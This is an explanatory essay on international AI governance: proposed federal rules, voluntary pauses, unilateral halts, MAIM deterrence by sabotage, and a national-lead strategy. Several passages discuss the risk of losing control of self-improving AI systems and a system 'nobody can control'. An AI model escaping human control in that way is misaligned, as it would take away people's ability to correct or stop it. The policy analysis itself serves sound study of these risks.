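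By November Amodei wanted compulsory rules, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for federal law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. Amodei also wants Congress to impose the 60-to-90-day waiting period on every leading laboratory.

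Anthropic postponed a training run, moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, and promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm the new one. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before presenting it as safety policy. The 14-day waiting period exempts safety research, and the company decides what qualifies.

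These are good reasons to doubt how much time voluntary pauses gain, but they also support Amodei's case for legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with much of the proposed law but worries that companies could pass audits without becoming safer. Anthropic and OpenAI had also given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

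Hours after the November essay, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity is easy to game and that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions. OpenAI's proposal would at least give treaty negotiators a number to discuss, but they would need a measure that tracks the danger.

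Amodei sees the SALT agreements as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express points out that SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions. A speed limit would therefore need the evaluators or inspectors in place first, in both China and the United States.

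Amodei also wants to slow down while widening the American lead through controls on chips and distillation. A game-theory preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, cited by The New Indian Express, models this situation, in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, greater fear of catastrophe ends the follower's sprint, but cutting its chip supply does not. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. Chip controls can still make a pause longer by slowing the follower, but they probably make it harder to persuade Beijing that the danger is shared.

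### Stopping alone to gain time for talks

A government could pause AI development at its own companies and use its lead to negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is less than the 10 to 14 months in the most optimistic estimate. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Each country that joins gives more time to recruit the next, so a partial deal with China is worth having even if it cannot last.

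Thezvi reports that Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian countries might get there first. Thezvi thinks this exaggerates the danger, since Chinese companies would then have to advance the frontier themselves. An account linked to Chinese state media complained that Washington had yet to show that safety rules applied to its own companies, and a halt would also address that complaint. However, a country that has already stopped has less to offer in negotiations, and its rival can use the time spent negotiating to catch up.

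Nuclear testing shows both effects. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years without producing a treaty. France tested its first bomb during it, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests. A treaty followed in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Hostile countries can evidently keep up a voluntary halt for more than a few months, but none of these three was about to lose a decisive advantage by waiting.

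Companies would keep accumulating chips during a halt. If a company doubles its computing power every six months, its first training run after a one-year pause could use four times as much as the run it postponed. Astral Codex Ten describes this compute overhang as a reason to prefer gradual progress, which gives people a chance to find problems in weaker systems. A sudden jump could follow a halt that ended without a treaty, unless the government also limited new data centres.

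### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI. They consider a moratorium unrealistic because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They argue that rivals will sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world with AI, since they would be in danger whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI, and that expecting sabotage leads each country to hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

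Sabotage could begin with spying and secret attacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a country could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, then missile strikes, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think the two sides don't need a lengthy negotiation, because they only have to understand their situation.

Deterrence still requires warning, because a rival has to see the project, decide that it is dangerous and disable it before it produces a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher doubt that countries could rely on always being fast enough. Getting enough visibility might take so much cooperation that the arrangement would resemble an off switch. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend an agreed ladder of responses, data centres far from cities, inspections, and understandings not to put data centres in bunkers. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic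 Missile Treaty, which took two and a half years to negotiate, as a precedent for the understandings on bunkers.

Delaney broke the argument into three claims and put a probability on each:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless: about 70%.
- China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months: about 60%.
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war: about 60%.

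The three probabilities multiply to about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the fear of it, would slow AI by six months or more. They are personal judgements, but multiplying them shows how many conditions have to be met. China also has to recognise the danger, as it would for a treaty, and Delaney notes that many influential people there doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

A leading country could also advance in steps too small to provoke an attack, since no obvious line separates a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Delaney's counterexample is NATO airspace, where Russia is deterred because it does not know exactly which intrusion would get an aircraft shot down. That kind of deterrence works when a late response is still useful, but it is less reassuring if a step could produce a system that nobody can control.

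Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often fail on their own, which helps covert saboteurs hide. This secrecy weakens sabotage as a deterrent, because a government that blames its own engineers will not learn that its rival has set a limit. Sabotage may also gain little time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant around 2010. Iran replaced them within months.

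The proposals also conflict over security. Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM would require AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival governments to spy on and damage them. Delaney therefore lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies for people who want MAIM to work. Most other proposals would have companies adopt stronger security, because a stolen model could erase the lead that makes a pause possible.

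Delaney sees how sabotage could help a treaty. If both countries expected attacks on any project that looked threatening, both would want a way to prove that theirs was harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues also hope that the standoff would encourage verification, and they do not expect it to last for decades. The danger is that the first serious attack could start a war between nuclear powers before inspections began.

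### Keeping a national lead

The remaining alternative is for one country to reach superintelligence first and use it to control what everybody else does. Barnett and Scher examine this as a US National Project and reject it. The country would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war, keep control of its systems while they improved themselves, and turn its advantage into lasting power over other nations. If each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

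Such a project doesn't depend on foreign governments seeing warning signs, but its leaders would have to notice that their own system was becoming unsafe, then stop while a rival was months behind. Barnett and Scher's list of open questions includes how the leaders would notice. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to lead officials to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control. For comparison, they note that the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They also doubt that China would stand by while the United States built such a project where satellites could see it.

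IFP recommends a milder version, in which the United States extends its lead to gain more time to manage automated research. It wants tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, action against distillation, and better protection for models. None of these measures requires another government's consent, so they can start before the danger is recognized, and they would make a unilateral pause last longer.

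IFP also wants Washington to use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification. Restricting a rival's technology while negotiating with it has a precedent, since the United States and its allies controlled technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the SALT and INF talks. But an AI treaty would probably regulate the same chips that Washington is trying to keep out of China, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably include relief from the export controls among their conditions for a treaty.
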